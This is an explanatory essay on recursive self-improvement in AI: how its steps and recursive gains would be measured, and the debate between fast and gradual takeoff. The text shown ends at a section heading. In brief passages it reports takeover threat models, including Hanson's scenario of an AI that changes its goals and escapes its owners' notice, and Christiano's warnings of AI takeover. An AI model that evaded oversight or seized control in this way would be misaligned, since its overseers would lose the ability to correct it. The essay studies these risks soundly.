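# How stepwise progress in self-improving AI would be observed and evaluated

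## What self-improvement, a step and a takeoff mean

*Self-improvement* means that an AI system, alone or with people, makes itself or its successor more capable. In *recursive self-improvement*, each improved system then helps to produce the next one. The idea is more than sixty years old, and for most of that time it was a thought experiment. It became a practical matter when AI companies began using their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for later models. Some researchers expect this process to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, while others expect years or decades of uneven progress. Both groups expect AI to keep improving, so further improvement alone does little to settle the disagreement. Measuring how large each improvement is, what resources it takes and whether it makes the next one easier can do more to settle it.

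### Good's argument and the term that grew out of it

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading models.

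*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an earlier version with more detail about the mechanism. Good supposed that engineers could first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, explain to it how it was built, and set it to work on a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. Good used "explosive" to mean development far faster than in any science until then, and he guessed 1978 as the date. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

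Good's argument makes it plausible that a machine better than people at design could design a better machine. It does not establish how much better each successor would be or how long each round would take, and those two quantities determine whether the result is an explosion or a slow climb. The argument does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, Good described a feedback process in technology, which can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together.

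The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the phrase "recursive self-improvement" into use. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he proposed a "seed AI", built to understand and modify itself, and divided any improving process into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains doing the work have stayed about the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, gains in the material also make the improver more intelligent.

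The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has since drifted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Economist Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which collects sixty years of definitions, includes one from the same month by Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece. Clark separated this "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. Companies also differ, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Under the broad definition,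 it began years ago, when programmers first used one generation of models to write code for the next.

### Better answers, better systems and better improvers

A chatbot that drafts an essay, criticises the draft and rewrites it has improved its answer, but the next day it starts with the same abilities as before. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates self-improvement from this kind of revision by what changes. In a technique called Self-Refine, one model generates an answer, comments on it and revises it, but the model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) stay the same.

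Self-improvement means that a system makes a lasting improvement to itself. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects which attempts to keep, and the model trains on those before the cycle repeats. The model may improve in every round, but the procedure its human designers wrote stays the same.

Becoming better at improving is a further matter, and the notation of Liu and colleagues makes the difference exact:

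*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X*ₖ is what changes in round *k*, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback, and *I*ₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. *X* is a draft in the essay-writing chatbot example and the model in STaR. In both cases *X* can get better round after round while *I* stays the same. A system has become better at improving only if the new *I* does its job better than the old one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

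The line is less clear in practice than in the formula, because the model is often part of the improver. A stronger model may write better practice problems for its successor, which makes the improver better even though nobody has changed the recipe. Conversely, a system that is free to edit its own recipe may make it no better. Evaluators therefore have to measure what the improver can do as well as read its design.

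The quantity to measure is *recursive gain*, an increase in a system's ability to make further improvements rather than in its task scores. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Sunehag (2026) counts recursive gain as positive when a system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Sunehag uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems.

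That continuation matters because one gain may not lead to another. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 annually. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It would compound only if the friend kept reinvesting the payments. Yudkowsky's software example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself up once, but running it on itself again brings no further gain.

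### Two systems with the same scores

A *step* is one completed round of improvement that produces a gain the system keeps, where the gain also holds up on tests that weren't used to find it. Separate tests are needed because an apparent gain can be luck. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 variants of a program, none of them truly better than the original, on a test whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the top variant will look about six and a half points better than the original. That lead will disappear on a fresh test, so the round doesn't count as a step.

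Two hypothetical systems each complete ten genuine steps and gain 10 points per step. System A takes 10 days for every step. System B also takes 10 days for its first step, but each later step takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Round | Total points, both systems | A: days for this round | A: total days | B: days for this round | B: total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
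| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 6.6 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 3.9 | 65.1 |

The two sets of scores form the same straight line when plotted against the number of rounds. When they are plotted against days, B's line bends upwards, and A has 60 points on the day B reaches 100. The recursive gain is visible only in the time or cost of each round, so a chart of scores by generation doesn't show it.

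The difference is also slow to appear. After three rounds B is less than three days ahead, which an ordinary delay could hide. A system C that cuts its rounds from 10 days to 9 once and then stops improving, as the compiler did, would need 91 days in all. Its first two rounds would take as long as B's, so the third round is the first that could distinguish the two systems.

If B's 10% cuts went on for ever, it would complete infinitely many rounds within 100 days. Yudkowsky describes a similar case, in which chip designers run as software on their own chips. Their first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the next takes 9, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite at a finite date. He adds that this is physically impossible. In any real system the cuts must shrink at some point, and much of the dispute about AI is over how much it will improve before that happens.

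Elapsed time can also mislead in both directions. B's owner might have rented more computers for each round, so that each round took fewer days but no less work. Sunehag makes this point about AI development as a whole. Progress can speed up even as comparable improvements take more and more total work, because more people and machines are working in parallel and sharing results. Conversely, later points may be harder to gain than early ones, in which case A, with its steady 10 days, has been getting better at improving. A fair comparison would give an older and a newer version of the system the same improvement to make and the same budget, and measure how much of it each uses.

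### Fast, gradual and software-only takeoff

A *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level. A *fast takeoff* takes months or less, and a *gradual takeoff* takes years or decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which is close to a fast takeoff. Three years of progress in three months would be an intelligence explosion in this sense, but it might end well short of far superhuman AI and so not be a fast takeoff.

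Other authors draw the line between slow and fast takeoffs differently, which makes older forecasts easy to misread. In a 2018 definition that Cunningham reproduces, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years would already be growing at several times its present rate. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of a slow takeoff that lasts fifty years, during which some people remain smarter than the machines.

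The starting point is also vague, since AI can be superhuman at mathematics and bad at something else. One usable marker for a particular field is what the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls parity, which is also in Cunningham's list. A field reaches parity when taking away the AI systems would, for the first time, slow it more than taking away all the people.

A *software-only takeoff* is a fast takeoff driven by better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. It gets so much attention because its feedback loop is short. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. Better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, so a takeoff that happens within months would probably have to come mostly from software.

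### What goes into AI progress

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same material in a different order. The labour consists of having the idea, writing the code and interpreting the results. Trying the idea on small models takes *experiment compute*, the computing power that developers spend on testing research ideas. If it works, the final training run takes training compute, usually on a far larger scale. The model also needs data to learn from, which may be text, code, worked solutions, or tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Finally, the researcher has to wait, since a large training run can last three months or more.

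These inputs depend on one another. Ten times as many researchers with the same computers would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. AI systems that do research labour also run on chips, so a developer has to divide its chips between AI workers, experiments and training. The usual measure of how much AI helps with research labour is *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. An uplift of three would triple AI progress only if the other inputs kept up.

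Developers can turn these inputs into better models in several ways. *Scaling* uses largely known methods with more computing power, more data and larger models. *Brute-force search* generates and tests many candidate solutions and keeps the best-scoring ones. A *single insight* is one new idea that yields a large jump in capability; the usual example is the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Projects combine all three, and the mix affects how well progress can be automated and how smooth it is.

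As researchers use up the easier ideas, new ones become harder to find. The *returns to research effort*, written *r*, measures whether gains in AI research ability outpace that growing difficulty. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

Two other measures describe the system's performance, like the points in the example of A and B. A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks into one score for comparing models from different years. A *time horizon* is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Either measure can rise even if the improver has not improved.

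### The position in late 2026

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and OpenAI and Google both describe AI assistance in nearly all of their technical work. People still set the direction. At Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remains much weaker at choosing goals, and staff decide which problems matter and which results to trust. The company says that Claude leads about a quarter of its model research and development, under human supervision. ABC News describes OpenAI's automated "research intern" as also carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction. In 2002 Yudkowsky described a stage at which the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. The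 present arrangement is close to that, though "almost entirely" may already be too strong.

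## The case for a fast takeoff and the steps it predicts

People still choose the goals at companies where AI does much of the work, so the case for a fast takeoff is about what would change once they no longer had to. Yudkowsky based his version on human evolution and the mathematics of feedback. A newer version is about what happens as software takes over the jobs of an AI company's research staff.

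### What the gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated fast takeoff in a long exchange of essays, which they and Sotala collected in a book. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*), which he nicknamed "FOOM". By "local" he meant that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected AI to raise growth across the whole economy.

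Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, and their brains have much the same overall anatomy, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a threshold, at which a few last changes turn a fairly capable mind into a vastly more capable one. The two lineages have been apart long enough to accumulate many adaptations, so the gap could also have built up through a long cascade of them.

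Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the same history to ask whether intelligence became harder to improve as it rose. If each gain needed ten times the hardware or effort of the last, self-improvement would soon stall. But human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the fossil record shows no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last.

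Yudkowsky also reasoned from the energy that brains use, about 20% of the human body's supply. If a mutation had let an early human do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking brought little extra advantage, natural selection would have favored saving the energy and brains would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, better algorithms can make extra computing power more valuable to an AI. Natural selection produced these improvements through random mutation, without foresight, so Yudkowsky expected researchers who grow smarter as they work to do much better.

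Yudkowsky acknowledges that much of the gap in this comparison may come from language and the number of people, since no single brain discovered electricity and put it to use. If the decisive change was learning to pass knowledge on, humanity has already had that gain and can't have it again. He replies that people may be barely over the threshold for sharing knowledge, since AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another and people can't. But he also grants that the first 1% of the way might have been worth more than the other 99%. Evolution is decent evidence against the idea that intelligence always gets exponentially harder to improve, but it provides little evidence about how fast an AI would improve.

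### When a system works on itself

Yudkowsky thinks the central unknown is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", which is how much more a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself. He explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose each time the team pulled a control rod out a little, then leveled off. Once *k* passed 1, the level kept rising without the team pulling the rod out any further.

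The delay between generations mattered too. With *k* at only 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late and the reaction depended on them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for new chip factories resembles the slow reactor, while one that can rewrite its software or rent more computers resembles the fast one. A fast takeoff therefore needs both good returns and short delays. With *k* below 1, Yudkowsky expects a "fizzle", in which even millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one. With *k* slightly above 1, growth looks like an economy's.

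Yudkowsky argues that an AI could gain more from reinvestment than economies do because its self-improvement would be strong rather than weak. People couldn't use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to get faster neurons or a better-designed brain. *Sustained Strong Recursion* tests the strength of such feedback with a thought experiment in which engineers at the chip maker Intel receive computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they can't copy them. Yudkowsky guessed that chips would then double in power every 17 months instead of every 18. He also imagines chip designers who run on their own chips, and they would work 64 times faster if someone gave them chips six doublings ahead.

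The Intel figure was a guess, and one reader objected that designing modern chips on ten-year-old computers would be impossible. The test is still a good one, and an AI company could run a version of it by giving some of its researchers last year's models and measuring how far they fall behind.

Yudkowsky therefore predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough". Let *y* stand for what the system has achieved. If outside researchers improve it at a constant rate *m*, then d*y*/d*t* = *m*, and progress is linear. If its rate of improvement is proportional to what it has already achieved, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and progress is exponential. Stronger feedback makes progress faster than exponential, and weak returns make it die out. He thinks a gentle takeoff is unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

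One reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that *m* can take any value. At 2% a year, growth is exponential but nobody would call it an explosion, so without an estimate of *m* the equation can't show whether growth will be fast or slow. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out intermediate speeds when he also held that no mathematics could predict the path. He answered that one can judge a target to be small without knowing where the shot will land, and that the range of speeds people would experience as gradual is a small target. That may be right, but it depends on how widely the possible speeds are spread, which he had not measured.

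He also expected sudden jumps in progress. For example, an AI might need fifty years to carry out the changes it has already planned, and then gain access to 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this made its research only ten times faster, the work would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine. He thought the biggest jump would come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

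### A feedback loop without a sudden insight

In the present-day argument, Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop made of ordinary research work. This loop does not require such a moment.

A fast takeoff begins with AI systems taking over research tasks, as they are already doing. Each task they take over adds to the company's effective workforce, and software workers are easy to multiply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas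 the leading companies employ thousands.

That figure assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems and that no computing power would go to customers. Even if expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the figure would still be 200,000.

The enlarged workforce then looks for better algorithms, training data and code. Some of its discoveries make models cheaper to run, so the same chips support more workers, and others make each worker more capable. The company puts the improved models back to work almost at once, and the cycle repeats. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly through better hardware. At those rates, a fully automated workforce would take between eight months and just over two years to grow a hundredfold. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades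 to grow that much.

Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it can do so much of the work. As AI replaces people on more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research. This is a gradual version of Yudkowsky's Intel example. A company that has automated a tenth of its research is like the engineers with better computers, one that has automated all of it is like the engineers who run on their own chips, and a company can move from the first stage to the second without a sudden jump.

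In one calculation, which uses central estimates of *r* (the returns to research effort) and assumes no other bottleneck, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, so most of the acceleration comes late. The whole period contains nine doublings, or a little over three years of progress at today's pace. Nobody knows how many doublings it would take to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, so nine may not be enough.

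### The frictions its supporters concede

Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow or stop the loop.

- **Diminishing returns.** Chip design, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. The main evidence that AI research can outrun this is the estimates of *r*, which are uncertain.
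- **Compute and data.** Ideas need testing, and tests may need more computing power as models grow. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Biology offers slower and noisier feedback, so the loop could run well ahead in some subjects and lag in others.
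- **Tasks that resist automation.** If people must still do a tenth of the work, at their old speed and in sequence with the rest, research can't go more than ten times faster however quick the machines are. A theoretical model by the AI researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks.
- **Processes that take time.** A company that needed a fresh three-month training run for every generation could complete at most four generations a year. It might get round this by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train faster.

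The evidence is weaker for the later items on that list. Chan and colleagues have historical data on diminishing returns and some on compute. They say they lack empirical data on which tasks will resist automation and direct evidence on slow processes. They also say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are close. They show how a fast takeoff could happen, but they can't yet show that nothing would prevent it.

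### The ladder of milestones in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, divided the self-improvement loop into dated steps. The first step in its *Timelines Forecast* is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters expected this step alone to speed up AI progress substantially. The next step is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at deciding what to investigate.

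AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns the superhuman researcher a speed-up of 25, meaning that one month brings as much software progress as people alone would make in 25 months. The speed-up is 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is vastly better than any human researcher. On a scale based on the range of human ability, it is twice as far above the superhuman researcher as the superhuman researcher is above a typical researcher at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task, brings a speed-up of 2,000.

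To date each milestone, the forecasters first estimate how long people would need to reach it from the previous one without AI help. They then run a simulation in which the AI speed-up rises between the two milestones. Suppose people would need ten years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. At 25 times the speed this would take about five months, and at 250 times about two weeks, so the simulation gives a figure between the two. The human-only time and the speed-up are both judgements. No one has measured how long people would take to build something vastly better than themselves, and an error in that estimate directly shifts the predicted date.

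The AI Futures Project later rebuilt its forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from an "automated coder", meaning the full automation of coding, and predicts it three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of the speed-up before coding is fully automated. The revision therefore affects the early steps, where the first evidence will come from.

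Beyond the automated coder, the new model relies on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Taste matters because compute for experiments is scarce, and a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same compute. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, describes this as a second phase, in which superhuman taste speeds up research beyond what automated coding has achieved. With Lifland's settings, the median run takes five years from automated coder to superintelligence. After allowing for considerations outside the model, Lifland puts the median at two years and Kokotajlo puts it at a year and a half. These estimates are longer than the "months or less" of a fast takeoff, although part of that time passes before AI matches people at research as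 a whole.

### What each version expects people to see first

If Yudkowsky is right, there may be little gradual self-improvement to observe. He expected an AI to improve only when its builders improved it, until something triggered explosive self-improvement. He allowed that some systems between these two states might make slow, steady progress by themselves, but thought this middle range could be narrow and that any system in it would be moving towards explosive growth. He was "greatly uncertain" what signs of competence an AI would give as it improved, a process that might take years or seconds.

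Yudkowsky also could not say where the tipping point lies. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding and an enormous amount of search, perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers had far more understanding and far less search, and after sixty years they had not set off an intelligence explosion. Some combination in between might set one off. His median guess was that it would take a system much better than a program that evolves designs by trial and error, but well short of a sped-up team of geniuses. He gave each new advance much less than an even chance of setting off the explosion, but thought it much more likely that one of them would do so within some number of decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that a sudden takeoff would leave little warning. But one reader of the 2008 essay noted that people might have years of notice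 if an AI must first be able to rewrite a textbook.

The newer argument implies many more predictions. If AI is gradually enlarging the research workforce, labour uplift should rise as models improve, and progress should quicken before anyone has automated the whole process. To detect the onset, Chan and colleagues would track the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvement in algorithms. Extrapolating from recent trends, they also project that AI research projects lasting several months will be automated by mid-2028. The public could check these predictions if companies release the figures.

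In Fermi's reactor, while *k* is below 1, each neutron from outside leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* rises gradually, anyone with an instrument can watch this total grow before the reaction sustains itself. If someone adds enough uranium at once to raise *k* from 0.5 to 1.5, the last reading before the jump is still 2, which gives no warning. Chan and colleagues expect AI to approach the threshold gradually, while Yudkowsky thought it might well jump past it.

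A two- or threefold speed-up, reached gradually and measured across many kinds of research work, would therefore favour the newer version over the older one. It would not show whether *k* will pass 1 or settle at 0.9, and someone who expects gradual progress could predict the same result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats METR's November 2026 estimate of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic as several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule.

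### How widely AI researchers hold these views

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so some researchers evidently accept that AI could recursively improve itself but doubt that this would lead to explosive growth.

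Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as judging which new ideas are good. Company researchers attributed their confidence to having seen firsthand how earlier objections failed. Others noted that believers tend to move to these companies, which also have an incentive to impress investors. Both explanations could be true, and an outsider can't use either to judge whose forecast is better.

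The signs participants said they would watch for fit the newer argument. They most often named coding ability, and some named longer time horizons or a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. One participant would see it as a sign of fast takeoff if companies kept their most advanced systems for internal use only. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on the matter expected companies to do this, in which case the public wouldn't see the best evidence.

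The study can't show what share of researchers expect a fast takeoff, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people who were not chosen at random, and the definition of an intelligence explosion that they read out mentioned self-sustaining, exponential growth but no length of time. Staff at the leading companies gave both pictures of how a takeoff might begin. One research scientist there described a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can reliably judge its own answers and human time stops limiting progress. Another expected something "much more gradual" and complained of an "all or nothing view" in which self-improvement isn't happening today and then one day somebody gets it to work.

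## The case for gradual progress and the steps it predicts

The case for gradual progress rests on several arguments, and a reply to one may not answer the others. Some concern whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Others concern how suddenly AI would start to matter, or how much each improvement helps with the next. Their proponents also disagree about what counts as gradual. Hanson, for example, thinks the world economy may eventually double every few months.

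### Many small innovations in many places

In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. Brains and computers both do such tasks by combining modules, each good at something specific. A system that innovates well across a wide range probably needs thousands of good modules, so a developer has no single place to improve its intelligence. Companies that find an improvement usually sell access to it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on it.

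Hanson was responding to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how one project's AI might overtake all of humanity. Such a project would start with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and Hanson asks how it could then innovate faster than everyone else combined. The feedback from better software to faster software development doesn't explain this, since other companies benefit from it too. He compares the idea to imagining, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith would forge "an industry" and brandish it in the town square, when industry actually took thousands of inventions and thousands of people.

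Hanson draws some of his evidence from his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw the choice of a system's overall design make a huge difference compared with getting the details right. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces fifteen arguments from one of Hanson's books. In one, Hanson responds to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that a small difference in brains could have been enough to start the sharing of culture. One reader complained that the research Hanson cites supports his claims less firmly than his wording suggests.

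Modern AI has weakened the picture of separate modules, because one language model now does many jobs that Hanson expected to need separate innovations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented the Transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Hanson's 2014 guess that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" looks far too slow. But the Transformer's inventors published it, and every leading company now uses it, which is how Hanson expected innovations to spread.

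A reader of the 2014 post argued instead that a new idea can reorganise what already exists without a thousand separate inventions. Malcolm McLean changed world trade by treating the container, rather than the cargo inside it, as the thing to transport. It's a fair example of a simple idea with enormous effects, though ports and shipping lines took decades to rebuild around it.

Hanson's arguments apply more to Yudkowsky's "local" takeoff than to the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, which could run at several companies at once. In 2023, in a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, he gave much less than a 1% chance to a scenario in which one AI rapidly outgrows its rivals, changes its goals and escapes its owners' notice. This scenario is much narrower than a fast takeoff. It would require an advance that is sudden, improves abilities broadly and stays secret for a long time,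 and he considers each of those rare. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his broader forecast of a transition lasting roughly a decade, at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years.

### A weaker version comes first

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as the next holder of Hanson's "gradualist torch". Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues that a worse version of a machine usually comes before a good one because it is easier to build. If an AI could transform the world, a slightly worse one could do almost as much, and its owners would have good reason to use it. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

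He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will have one that is mediocre at it and improves more slowly. The gap between chimpanzees and humans didn't trouble him much, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the historical pattern.

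By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, output takes more than 23 years to double. Even a takeoff that is slow by this test would bring the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

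Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that gradual progress can still be fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which the post discusses, AI goes from 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not one that flew 80% slower, and that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. On mediocre self-improvement, he returned to his comparison with a nuclear reactor, where a *k* of 0.999 and a *k* of 1.001 produce hugely different results. This comparison supports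 his view only if AI crosses the range between them quickly.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy. Growth might then stay at around 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore those obstacles appeared. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that is sceptical of explosive growth, offers some support for the claim about regulation and bureaucracy. It distinguishes how fast models improve from how fast society adopts them. Adoption depends on courts, regulators and old computer systems, which better models don't remove.

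Output can therefore be a late indicator of what AI is doing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* develops this objection by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth. Someone watching only total output would see little until the third year, even though the AI part had grown at the same rate throughout.

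Language models already do a lot of valuable work, which fits Christiano's view that weaker systems would be useful. But world output has not doubled over any four-year period, and he now thinks far more powerful AI could be close. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. According to Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

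That would leave very little time for a four-year doubling to come first. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even while he was arguing for a slow one. His warnings show that a gradualist doesn't necessarily think there is plenty of time.

### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), François Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on its situation. In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that people are currently limited more by their environment than by their brains. On this view, giving an AI a better "brain" would help only until its surroundings held it back.

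Chollet also thought that people already had plenty of experience with self-improving systems, such as science, which produces instruments, computers and methods that help with more science. Mind Matters (2018) reports his view that science nevertheless advances at a linear pace. He attributed this to obstacles that grow along with the means of overcoming them. As a field expands, new results take more effort, researchers need longer training, and coordinating them gets harder.

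Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, his own research institute. Chollet had accused believers in an explosion of treating intelligence as a "superpower" that gives almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilisation of 2017 might look like magic to people in 1517.

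The chimpanzee example is a good answer to the claim about surroundings. People have raised apes in their homes, and none of those apes learned algebra, so a rich environment can't make up for everything a brain lacks. The example from 1517 supports Yudkowsky less, since that change took five centuries and needed a whole civilisation.

Science is also an imperfect guide to what AI could do. Better science has given scientists better tools but has left them with much the same brains, whereas better AI research could improve the AIs doing the research. Chollet's explanation also depends on how fast the effort grows. If steady progress has required ever more researchers, then a sudden, much faster growth in the research workforce could speed up progress even if his obstacles remain. Chan and colleagues expect automation to produce such growth. Chollet's example gives a good reason to expect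 rising difficulty, but it can't show that difficulty will rise fast enough to offset the work of millions of AI workers.

### Friction inside the research process

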